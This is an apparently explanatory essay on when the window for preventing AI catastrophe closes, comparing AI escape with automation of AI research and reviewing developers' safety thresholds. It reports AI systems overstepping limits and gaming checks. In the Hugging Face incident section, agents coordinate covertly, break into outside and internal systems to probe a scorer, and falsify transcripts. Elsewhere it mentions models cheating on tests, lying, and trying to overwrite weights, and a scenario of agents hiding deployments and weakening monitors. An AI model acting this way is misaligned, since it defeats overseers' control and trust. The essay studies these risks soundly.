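# Automation of AI research as a definition of the AI point of no return

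## The warning window and the point of no return

In discussions of the risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the point of no return is the time after which a specified group of people can no longer substantially reduce the risk with the means it has. The idea matters for any plan that relies on companies and governments acting after a warning, such as an accident or an alarming test result, shows that AI is dangerous. The warning window is the period between a detectable warning and the point at which a preventive response comes too late. Some people place its end at the moment an AI system escapes human control, and others at the moment AI can do most of the research that produces better AI. The choice affects how much time people appear to have and what they should do with it.

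### Warnings about AI

A warning shot is an event, short of catastrophe, that shows people the danger and could prompt a response. *Warning shot*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, instead limits the term to global catastrophes that indirectly lower the risk of human extinction by making people worry more about the next one. It classes lesser alarms as "warning signs", which can include even a persuasive book.

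In July 2026, OpenAI's models accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach is a warning shot in the wider sense. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI had not noticed its agent's days-long attack. The breach did not produce agreement on how to respond. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington that week pressing for a speedy release of the model responsible. The same week, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build ways to slow AI development, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

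The essayist Gwern writes that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation." Because nothing terrible happened this time, anyone who wishes to can dismiss the episode as a minor bug. Gwern was writing about Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that turned hostile to some of its users in 2023, but the same problem applies to the warning window. If people disagree about whether a warning has occurred, they will also disagree about whether the window has opened.

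Much of the worry concerns misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares list cases already public by 2025. Anthropic's Claude models cheated on coding problems, and a version of OpenAI's o1 lied and tried to overwrite its successor's weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour). Yudkowsky and Soares describe the public response as a shrug. They say this is partly because each incident came in its least worrying form, in a contrived laboratory setting and only some of the time, and that a slightly worse incident later will therefore not be news either.

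Frontier AI research is the engineering and research that leading developers do to build their next, more capable models. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide this work into four activities: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. The engineering includes tasks such as fixing a fault in the code that spreads an experiment across many machines, while the research includes judging which of two untested ideas is more likely to improve a model.

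### Kokotajlo's argument

In October 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster later known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published the essay *The date of AI Takeover*. It began with the career advice that if AI may take over the world soon, people who want to prevent that should avoid plans that take a long time to produce results. Kokotajlo argued that they should plan around the day they "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". He thought people were instead picturing the day when AI systems would have firm political control, giving orders and monopolising violence. The day that mattered for planning, he wrote, might come years before even the familiar milestones, such as the doubling of world output within four years.

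The argument rests on three examples. In one, a developer has built a superhuman AI agent and still keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon have agents of their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger, so they will release theirs. The only available defence will be another unaligned AI. The AI takeover may take years, but the people worried about it can no longer change the outcome.

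In Kokotajlo's next case, weak and narrow AIs have spread through the economy, but there are no superhuman systems. AI abilities are improving much faster than safety techniques, and the industry is so lucrative that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow it down. People wish they had started safety research, or a political movement, while the opposition was weaker. In the remaining example, AI is good at little except persuasion, and it has made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. The people who care about the risk may also have fallen out with each other, or become worse at finding good plans.

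Of Kokotajlo's three cases, the one that looks most like science fiction involves no escaped AI; the agent is "still in its box". The cases therefore count against treating escape as the only way to run out of time. They do not directly support automated research as the marker, since none of them involves it. The window closes in the confined-agent case because there is too little time to persuade competitors, and in the other two because of politics.

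The essay quotes Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of an irrevocable collapse of civilisation), making a similar point. Ord drew a comparison with climate change, where effects lag so far behind their causes that the decisive moment can pass long before the damage arrives. He concluded that people should pay more attention to "the time when you can do something about it" than to the time of the event itself.

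### The ball and the net

One critic objected that Kokotajlo had treated the point of no return as a feature of the world, when it exists only relative to a class of interventions. For example, when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball from hitting the ground depends on the means of stopping it. Suppose someone drops a 1-kilogram ball, and the only way to stop it is a net that can hold anything with a momentum of up to *X* kilogram-metres per second. The ball gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second, so after *t* seconds its momentum is 9.8*t*, and the net fails once *t* exceeds *X*/9.8. A net with a limit of 19.6 works for two seconds, and one twice as strong works for four. The ball's point of no return therefore can't be used to decide how strong a net to buy, because it depends on the strength of the net.

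Kokotajlo agreed with the substance but denied having made the mistake. The essay refers to a day on which "we AI risk reducers" lose an ability, so it already ties the date to a particular group with a particular amount of influence. That is a fair defence regarding the group, but the essay doesn't state the means, which the net stands for.

The critic's further objection is harder to answer. An AI takeover would be a physical event that a historian could date, whereas influence is lost gradually, through countless small losses. A pessimist about alignment would say that much of it was lost long ago, some when OpenAI was founded and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on the problem. Kokotajlo's essay acknowledges, but only in a closing paragraph, that control might be lost over several years and that the process may already have begun. Kokotajlo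 replied to the critic that the loss is relative to the influence a group has now, so the point of no return comes when most of that remaining influence is gone. But this baseline depends on when the question is asked, so people asking in different years can reach different dates without disagreeing about any fact.

Influence may not fall steadily. People who want to prevent a disaster learn more about it as it approaches, so they may be able to do more next year than they can today, even as some of their options disappear. Political will also changes. A government that refuses to restrain AI this year may agree to do so after an election, so its refusal is a point of no return only if the institutions that could change course have lost their independence, or if the change comes too late to have any effect.

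The idea is still useful. Someone planning to deflect an asteroid needs to know the last day a launch would work, which depends on the rocket and comes before the day of impact. But anyone who proposes a closing date for AI has to say who is acting, by what means, and how long those means take to work. If a measure must be in force by some date *T* and takes a period *r* to prepare, the last useful day to begin is *T* − *r*. For the same *T*, a legislature that needs two years to pass a law has to begin about two years earlier than a company that can halt a training run in an afternoon.

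In the July 2026 employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,224 signatories write that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace AI development deliberately. The letter, endorsed by both OpenAI and Anthropic, asks the US government to support an international effort to create those tools, but does not ask anyone to slow down now. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and adds that without groundwork in advance, governments and companies will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. If that is right, the date the window closes is partly a matter of choice, because preparation shortens *r*.

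### Two closing dates

For a warning shot to lead to prevention, several conditions must hold. People have to notice the event, be surprised by it, and blame AI, not only the terrorist or police force that used it. They also have to respond by wanting less AI development rather than more, and somebody needs to have a workable policy ready. The event must also be timely, meaning that it comes before the window for an effective preventive response has closed. Public alarm can make up for weakness in some of the other conditions, but even a very shocking event is useless for prevention if it comes too late.

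A disaster that warns governments about AI can also keep them from acting on the warning in time. If someone caused a severe pandemic with the help of AI, governments would be busy caring for the sick, while AI development might continue at close to its previous pace. By the time officials could turn to AI policy, it might be too late.

Under the escape definition, one of the two main proposals for the closing date, the warning window closes when an AI system runs outside human control and nobody can bring it back or shut it down. The reasoning is that people can correct a dangerous system or switch it off as long as they control the computers it runs on.

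Under the automation definition, the warning window closes when AI can do most frontier AI research, even if every system is still on its developer's own machines. The reasoning is that oversight may fall so far behind the research that people no longer find problems in time to fix them.

The definition of the point of no return determines which events can serve as warnings. Common candidates for a future warning shot include an AI that has escaped and has its own money and computing power, and AI research that no longer directly involves people. If the window closes at escape, an irreversible escape would come too late to be a warning, but the automation of research could be one if it came earlier. If the window closes when research is fully automated, people would have to respond to something earlier, such as a half-automated laboratory or a failed escape attempt.

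Yudkowsky and Soares make the simplest case for defining the point of no return as an AI's escape. They expect AIs to try a little harder to escape each time and people to get used to the attempts, until one succeeds and it is too late. They also think a rogue superintelligence would come without warning shots, so any useful warning has to come from a much weaker system. On this argument the warning window closes at escape at the latest, but it could close earlier, and they advise against waiting for any further warning.

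The letter that Mowshowitz reprints supports the premise of the automation definition. Its signatories say that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and they see a real risk that AI capabilities will then outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They also say the size of the acceleration is hard to predict. Someone can accept all of this and still think that slower, well-supervised automation would leave time to act.

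Scientists were discussing both events well before 2026. In March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing, they agreed on a list of things no AI should do. Under the first item in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI should be able to "copy or improve itself" without explicit human approval and assistance. The ban also covers creating new systems of equal or greater ability. The signatories did not say whether copying or self-improvement would be harder to recover from, but they wanted tests for both in place before either became a meaningful risk.

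The statement's wording applies more clearly to escape than to automation. A system that copies itself to outside computers against its developer's wishes has clearly crossed the line. If AI does nearly all the work of building each new model and a company's managers approve it, the company has given its approval, but it is doubtful that it has also given "assistance", and the statement doesn't define how much assistance would be enough.

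## Closing the window at escape from human control

An escape ends the warning window only if three conditions hold at once: the AI system runs without its developer's permission, it obtains the computing power it needs to keep running, and people cannot find it or cannot remove it.

If any one of these conditions fails, people still have a way to respond. A hidden copy that can't secure computing power stops when somebody switches off the machine it is on. If a copy has plenty of computing power but investigators know where it is and can reach it, the owners of the machines it runs on can delete it. A system that runs with permission has not escaped, since its developer can withdraw that permission. However, hospitals, banks and armies might come to depend so heavily on an authorised system that nobody dares to turn it off. People would then have lost control in a way that the escape definition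 does not cover.

Removal is the least definite of the conditions because it depends on what people are willing to do. Removing an AI that had copied itself across many data centres might require shutting down large parts of the internet, according to Vox. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the think tank RAND, examines that option, along with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse and the use of a specialised AI against the rogue one. A government would probably not shut down the internet over an AI that had only stolen some money. It might do so once the AI had killed people, but by then there could be many more copies. In practice, the window closes when the strongest remedy that anyone would use stops working, which may happen well before removal becomes physically impossible.

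### The ability to escape

Safety policies have mostly dealt with whether a model could escape, rather than whether it would, because a developer can test for the ability in advance. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), which the company has since retired, was an early formal example. It set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might pose a heightened risk unless the company added safeguards. A model reached "Autonomy level 1" if it could acquire resources on its own and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models every time the effective computing power behind them grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. It wanted the tests to give a warning early enough to leave a safety buffer before a model reached the threshold.

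Autonomy level 1 covers computing power well but doesn't address removal, so a model could meet it even if the police could find every copy within an hour. Google DeepMind also classed the level as a misuse risk, meaning that bad actors might use such a model, and said a later version might add protection against misaligned AI. The threshold therefore marked a stage at which an escape would become easier to imagine and a company could still do something about it, rather than defining the point of no return.

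Evidence about the ability has accumulated since then. Clark's *Import AI 467* reports that in 2026 researchers built a prototype of a computer virus that sustains itself by running an AI model on the machines it infects. In May of that year METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models independently, published a study of the risk of rogue AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, the study found that agents could secretly start limited rogue deployments (copies that run without authorisation), but that these would not survive a thorough investigation.

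### Degrees of loss of control

In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) treat loss of control as a matter of degree rather than something that either has or hasn't happened. They sort events into three degrees by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

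- **Deviation** is a small harm that people can contain easily. In one case OpenAI's Operator agent bought something for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can contain it, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

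The threshold between the lower two degrees is about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure Stix and colleagues adapted from the US government's criteria for a national-level event. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. Eight of the 12 were Bounded, and the other four, which all ended in extinction, were Strict.

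None of these boundaries marks the point of no return. In a Bounded event people eventually recover, so the window for preventing something worse is still open. Strict loss of control comes too late, because containment would have become impossible some time before the last person died. The method also has a difficulty, because Stix and colleagues used a single estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence, while acknowledging that the two do not always match. Their graph therefore has no proper place for the most important case under the escape definition, an AI that nobody can remove but that does no damage in its first year.

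Official definitions of loss of control differ on whether the loss must be lasting. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Read literally, the European wording would cover an incident in which an AI coding agent wiped a production database against explicit instructions, though Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant anything so broad. The escape definition needs the report's stricter wording, because the window is still open if the owner can switch the system off the same afternoon.

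### The Hugging Face break-in

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of AI agents breaking through the limits around them. It began while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models on a set of problems called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. Many of the agents had problems that may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

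METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the research group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that were not supposed to communicate with each other had shared a message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

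OpenAI (2026) first described the attack as a search for the test's solutions, but METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had a general way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to reject answers that they had obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The agents were trying to pass a test, and METR's account of their reasoning does not describe a plan to operate independently of OpenAI.

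The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on July 11. Many of their runs ended early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on July 13. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose model was responsible. It reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts.

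OpenAI took longer. Its agents turned to the company's own research network and had gained administrator access to part of it by July 19, when a security alert led staff to investigate. On July 20 the staff connected the activity to Hugging Face, and the company stopped the test. By July 23, OpenAI had locked away the weights and shut down all the work it knew of that used the research model's family. On July 29 it found one more version still in use and shut it down.

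The agents had clearly accessed systems without permission, and the breach was serious. But the warning window stayed open because the agents were running in a test that OpenAI had started, and although they used some outside machines as staging posts, they depended on OpenAI to keep the models running. Once people understood what was happening, they could end it by stopping the test and securing the weights.

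The record on detection is much less reassuring. In late May, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On June 27, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, and the responders on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. The company discovered a serious compromise on July 5, made repairs, and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. OpenAI had software that monitors its models' written reasoning but had not applied it to this test. The company estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

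METR also found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. The examples it saw were small, obvious trials aimed at the automated scorer rather than at people, but better falsifications would have been harder to see. The investigation covered events only up to July 13, and the volume of material forced METR to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. The incident is therefore good evidence that people could remove these agents, but weaker evidence that they would find more careful ones.

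### Dependence on people

An AI that did get away would still need hardware that people make, power and repair. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, has proposed a "self-sufficient AI population" as the milestone for the end of this dependence. This is a set of AI systems, together with the machines and industry that sustain them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to keep power stations working, replace worn-out equipment, and eventually mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and make chips from them. An AI might be intelligent enough to run a power station through robots, but it could still fail when people died if they had never handed the power stations over.

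Before AI is self-sufficient, an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself. So even if nobody can find an escaped system's copies, the people who run the chip factories and power stations may be able to stop it by refusing to supply it. But its existing chips would keep working, and cutting off its power would probably cut off a city's too. The workers would also have to act together against a system that might threaten or persuade them. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for important physical work. The window could therefore close long before AI is self-sufficient.

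Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* about when AI will stop depending on humans. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he allows a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

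Lee's doubts come largely from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he saw a company's delivery robots working well on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company is much larger now, but its robots are still not everywhere. He expects humanoid robots to be harder. Machines lack the fine sense of touch of human hands, and a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Even after a good prototype exists, he thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to produce enough cheap and durable robots, and that companies will meanwhile find it cheaper to automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest.

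Lee's other objection concerns unwritten knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this kind of work, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error. She also thinks that robots are limited more by their "brains" than by their bodies, and that a very capable AI might use some biologically inspired technology instead of robots. Lee does not rule that out, but thinks the technology could take decades to develop.

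The number of people an AI needs matters more for the warning window than the date when it needs none. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. If it needed only a few thousand, coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough. Lee finds such a low number implausible because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. He accepts that an AI could in theory direct a whole society through human workers with cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he doubts that people would put up with it. If Lee is right about the robots, people will have a physical means of stopping an escaped AI for decades, but whether they could agree to use it is a political question that neither forecast settles.

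### Escape as a deadline

One argument for ending the window at escape is that escape is an event. People can define it in advance, rehearse a response and later reconstruct what happened, as OpenAI did almost day by day for July 2026. Another is that escape is directly linked to irreversibility. Once a system meets all three conditions, people have lost the chance to correct it, and they can conclude this without a further theory about how well oversight works.

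Part of this strength comes from the wording, however. Irreversibility follows automatically once "people cannot remove it" is in the definition, but it is hard to know whether that condition holds, and people may find out late. In a RAND crisis exercise, participants advising the US president did not learn that uncontrolled AI agents were behind a cyberattack until about a week of game time after it began. By then the agents were already spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be hard to say when it happened, especially in advance. If people can date the point of no return only afterwards, the definition is of little use in deciding when to act.

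Humans might also lose control of AI while every model remains on its developer's computers. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written after the investigation, Cotra described how agents might set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company. They could weaken the monitoring meant to catch them and draw in newer, more capable models. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, the hidden group could gain control of future AI development. In August 2026, Cotra expected frontier agents to be able to set up such a deployment within about six months, but she did not say that a takeover would follow on the same schedule.

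It is unclear whether a hidden deployment inside the company counts as an escape. It meets the three conditions, at least while it stays hidden, because the agents would be running without permission, on computing power they had taken from the company, and people could not remove agents they did not know about. But the agents would still be on the company's own computers, so a company watching only for stolen weights or copies on outside servers would not detect an escape. Including such cases makes the definition more accurate but loses some of the concreteness that made it attractive. Even then, the definition leaves out cases where people lose effective oversight of systems they have fully authorised.

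Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, puts the deadline earlier still. In an interview reported by Gardels in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, he says that the loss of control is not a sharp transition. An earlier transition, which he says is much harder to see, happens when the time left before people lose control becomes shorter than the time they need to learn how to keep it. This is the *T* − *r* of the previous section, with *T* as the loss of control and *r* as the time needed to solve the control problem. Russell says most of the people he talks to believe that date has already passed. Their opinion is hard to check, since nobody knows how long the problem will take to solve. It also assumes that *T* is fixed, but a slowdown in AI development would delay it.

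## Closing the window at the automation of AI research

The automation definition depends on whether AI can do most frontier AI research, which a developer can try to measure while it is happening. But "most" can refer to several quantities, and a company can be far along on one while it has hardly moved on another. Cotra warns on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

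### Three measures of automation

The easiest measure to collect is the share of research work that AI does, counted in tasks or in the hours people would have needed for them. According to a figure OpenAI published, its AI agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers work (Kahn, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, 2026), which comes to a share of 75%.

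A high AI share of research hours can be misleading. Agents are cheap enough to do work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as running fifty versions of an experiment when a researcher would have run three. The extra runs raise AI's share without reducing the researchers' own work. Counting hours also gives a week of routine debugging the same weight as a week spent deciding what kind of model to build next, although a bad decision could waste months.

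The research speed-up is the rate of AI progress with AI assistance divided by the rate without it. At a speed-up of 2, a company makes as much progress in six months as it would make in a year without AI. The speed-up is closer to what worries people about automation, because it affects how often overseers face a more capable model. But nobody can observe the rate without AI, since that would require a second copy of the company that used no AI tools. A company instead compares its progress with its own past, and then has to separate the effect of AI from the effects of more staff and more chips.

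A removal test measures how much the company still depends on people by how much AI progress would slow if the human researchers left. The share of research done by AI and the speed-up from AI can't show this.

Let *H* be the rate of progress when people work without AI, *A* the rate when AI works without people, and *C* the rate when they work together. The research speed-up is *C*/*H*. Removing the people would lower the rate by a fraction 1 − *A*/*C*, and removing the AI would lower it by 1 − *H*/*C*. Because *A* does not appear in the speed-up, a company could know its speed-up exactly without knowing how fast its AI would make progress alone.

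### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra uses removal tests to define three milestones, which apply to any industry:

- **Adequacy** is the point at which AI can first make some progress with no people at all, however slowly (*A* > 0).
- **Parity** is the point at which removing the AI would first slow progress more than removing all the people.
- **Supremacy** is the point at which progress would first speed up if the people left (*A* > *C*).

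Farming has not reached even adequacy, because the machines would stand idle and output would fall by 100% if people stopped working. Cotra guesses that yields would also fall by well over 90% if farmers had to give up their machines. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive. A company that would be crippled without its AI may therefore be just as crippled without its researchers. Chess, by contrast, is past supremacy, since a human partner can only make a computer play worse.

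Both losses are fractions of the same combined rate *C*, so removing the AI causes a larger loss than removing the people whenever *A* is greater than *H*. A company therefore reaches parity when its AI working alone would make faster progress than its people working alone. The people may still be better at many important parts of the work, and the company may still be much slower without them.

Cotra's definition of the full automation of AI research requires more than parity. If the leading AI company fired its entire technical staff, its technical progress on relevant benchmarks would have to slow by less than 25%. In the notation above, *A* has to exceed 0.75*C*. Any company that passes this test with a speed-up above 4/3 has also reached parity. Cotra calls the 25% figure "pretty arbitrary", and a different figure would move the date.

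No company will fire its researchers to test whether AI has reached adequacy in AI research. It could run a smaller trial in which one team leaves its project to agents for a fortnight, but the agents might get through it by relying on decisions the team had already made. Cotra thinks that AI has not yet reached adequacy and that progress would stop within weeks if agents replaced all the people, though she is not certain of this. Of Cotra's milestones, adequacy would give the earliest warning, but it is also the one people are most likely to miss. She expects it to be hard to spot because nobody would bother to hand research over to AI that could barely do it.

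### A worked example

Suppose AI does a share *p* of the research and does it *s* times as fast as people would, while people do the rest at their usual speed. If the tasks follow one another, and the whole job used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*. The research speed-up is therefore

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

This formula is called Amdahl's law. With *p* = 0.9 and *s* = 10, people's part of the job takes 0.1 of the original time and the AI's part takes 0.09, so the whole job takes 0.19 and the speed-up is about 5.3. The tenth of the work that people do takes up more than half of that time.

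If the company loses its people, AI has to do their tenth of the work as well. If AI does that tenth at one tenth of human speed, perhaps because it involves judging which untested idea is worth a large experiment, the tenth takes a whole unit of time and the full job takes 1.09 units. The company then makes progress slightly more slowly than it did before it had any AI, and about 83% more slowly than with people and AI together. If the company loses the AI instead, the job takes 1 unit again, and progress is 81% slower than with both.

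This system does 90% of the work and passes a doubling threshold with plenty to spare. It also falls just short of parity and badly fails the 25% test. Its position on Cotra's scale depends entirely on how well it handles the last tenth:

| AI's speed on the last tenth, compared with people | Progress after the people leave | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% slower | None |
| 1% | 98% slower | Adequacy |
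| 10% | 83% slower | Adequacy |
| 50% | 34% slower | Parity |
| 75% | 15% slower | Cotra's 25% test |
| 200% | 36% faster | Supremacy |

To reach parity, the AI must do the last tenth of the work at about 11% of human speed, and to pass the 25% test it must reach about 61%. As long as people go on doing their part, the AI's share is 90% and the speed-up is 5.3 in every row. A company that tracked only those two numbers could therefore pass all of Cotra's milestones without seeing either number change.

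When AI does less of the work, the part left to people limits the speed-up. At *p* = 0.5, people's half still takes half the original time however fast the AI is, so the speed-up cannot exceed 2. Taken most literally, "most" means just over half of the work, and a company at that point could only about double its pace even if its AI finished every task instantly. If the AI works ten times as fast as people, the company doubles its original pace when AI does about 56% of the work and reaches five times that pace at about 89%.

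The formula leaves out the time that researchers spend waiting for computers. A shortage of computing power limits the overall speed-up, but it also makes the researchers look more dispensable because the 25% test becomes easier to pass. The system in the example makes the researchers' own work 5.3 times as fast. If half of the calendar time before AI went on waiting for experiments to finish, and AI does nothing to shorten the wait, overall progress is only about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. To pass the 25% test, however, AI needs only about 20% of human speed on the last tenth, because the company would have spent much of the extra time waiting anyway.

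### The developers' thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each set capability thresholds for AI research, and each company combines the measures differently.

In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, either of two findings is enough. One is that the company's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in aggregate AI capabilities that is twice as fast as both what it would otherwise expect and the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

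Version 3.0 of the policy referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, and some readers thought this doubling might mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities. In the example with waiting time, the system would have easily met the threshold on the productivity reading but missed it on the intended one. In the policy's own example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold combined gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

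Anthropic revised the threshold again in July to exclude cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. If new ideas became so hard to find that progress would have halved, and AI restored it to its old rate, AI would be speeding up research by a factor of 2 but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend could well continue at a steady pace, whereas the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing and building their own more capable successors). This exclusion makes sense for a warning about acceleration, but AI might still be doing most of the research in the steady case, so the window could have closed under the automation definition without Anthropic's threshold being met.

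At the threshold, Anthropic plans to work on unusually ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, and use AI to search the logs for signs of trouble. It also plans to assess alignment systematically and write risk reports that at least one outside party reviews. It recommends much more for the whole industry, including a strong argument that neither the models nor anyone with access to them, up to the chief executive, is likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone. It commits to delaying development, if necessary, when it is clearly ahead of every competitor or when all competitors with comparable models can already make strong arguments for safety.

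These commitments replaced stricter ones, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. Until February 2026, Anthropic also had a lower threshold, which a model would reach if it could do the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. On February 10, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out this threshold with confidence, and two weeks later it dropped the threshold from the new version. Anthropic justified the wider rewrite partly by saying that the very burdensome consequences of reaching a threshold had given it a reason not to declare that it had reached one. Anyone who wants a developer to announce the point of no return would face the same problem.

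OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. High models require stronger security controls. A model is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is an agent that is superhuman as a research scientist. The lagging indicator is progress as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, made in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, at a pace sustained for several months. At Critical, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

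OpenAI's reasoning is close to the argument for the automation definition. It fears that new capabilities and risks could appear so quickly that its current oversight practices would not be enough to find and reduce them, including risks to human control of the system itself. But the lagging indicator comes late for this purpose, because six months at five times the 2024 pace would produce as much progress as two and a half years at the 2024 pace before the indicator was met. OpenAI also leaves "several months" and "superhuman" undefined, so people could disagree about whether a model had reached the level.

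OpenAI has already found that a model reached the Critical level in another category, cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August 18, 2026, OpenAI had paused work on its Astra model because the model might have reached that level. On September 3, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached it and released the model the same day. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the protections it had added, including stricter isolation and monitoring of the model's full activity. In that case, "halt" meant a short pause while OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. The thresholds for self-improvement may also change, since OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the whole framework.

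Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) also has two levels. A model reaches "acceleration level 1" when people have used it to speed up AI development, and progress has accelerated substantially from historical rates. It reaches "automation level 1" when it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

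Google recommends securing model weights to level 3 on RAND's scale at the acceleration level and to level 4 at the automation level, and adds that the whole field would have to adopt level 4. At both the acceleration and automation levels, Google also calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body must accept the argument before Google releases the model or puts it to high-risk use inside the company. Google does not require this approval for further development, so a model at automation level 1 could help train its successor before the review was finished, unless Google classed that work as high-risk use.

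None of the three companies presents its threshold as a point of no return. OpenAI comes closest when it calls rapid self-improvement a "potentially irremediable risk", but its response is to halt development, which would be pointless if it were already too late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls Anthropic's threshold an "early warning threshold". METR thought that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed it, but agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic decided in November that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it had.

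### Ability and use

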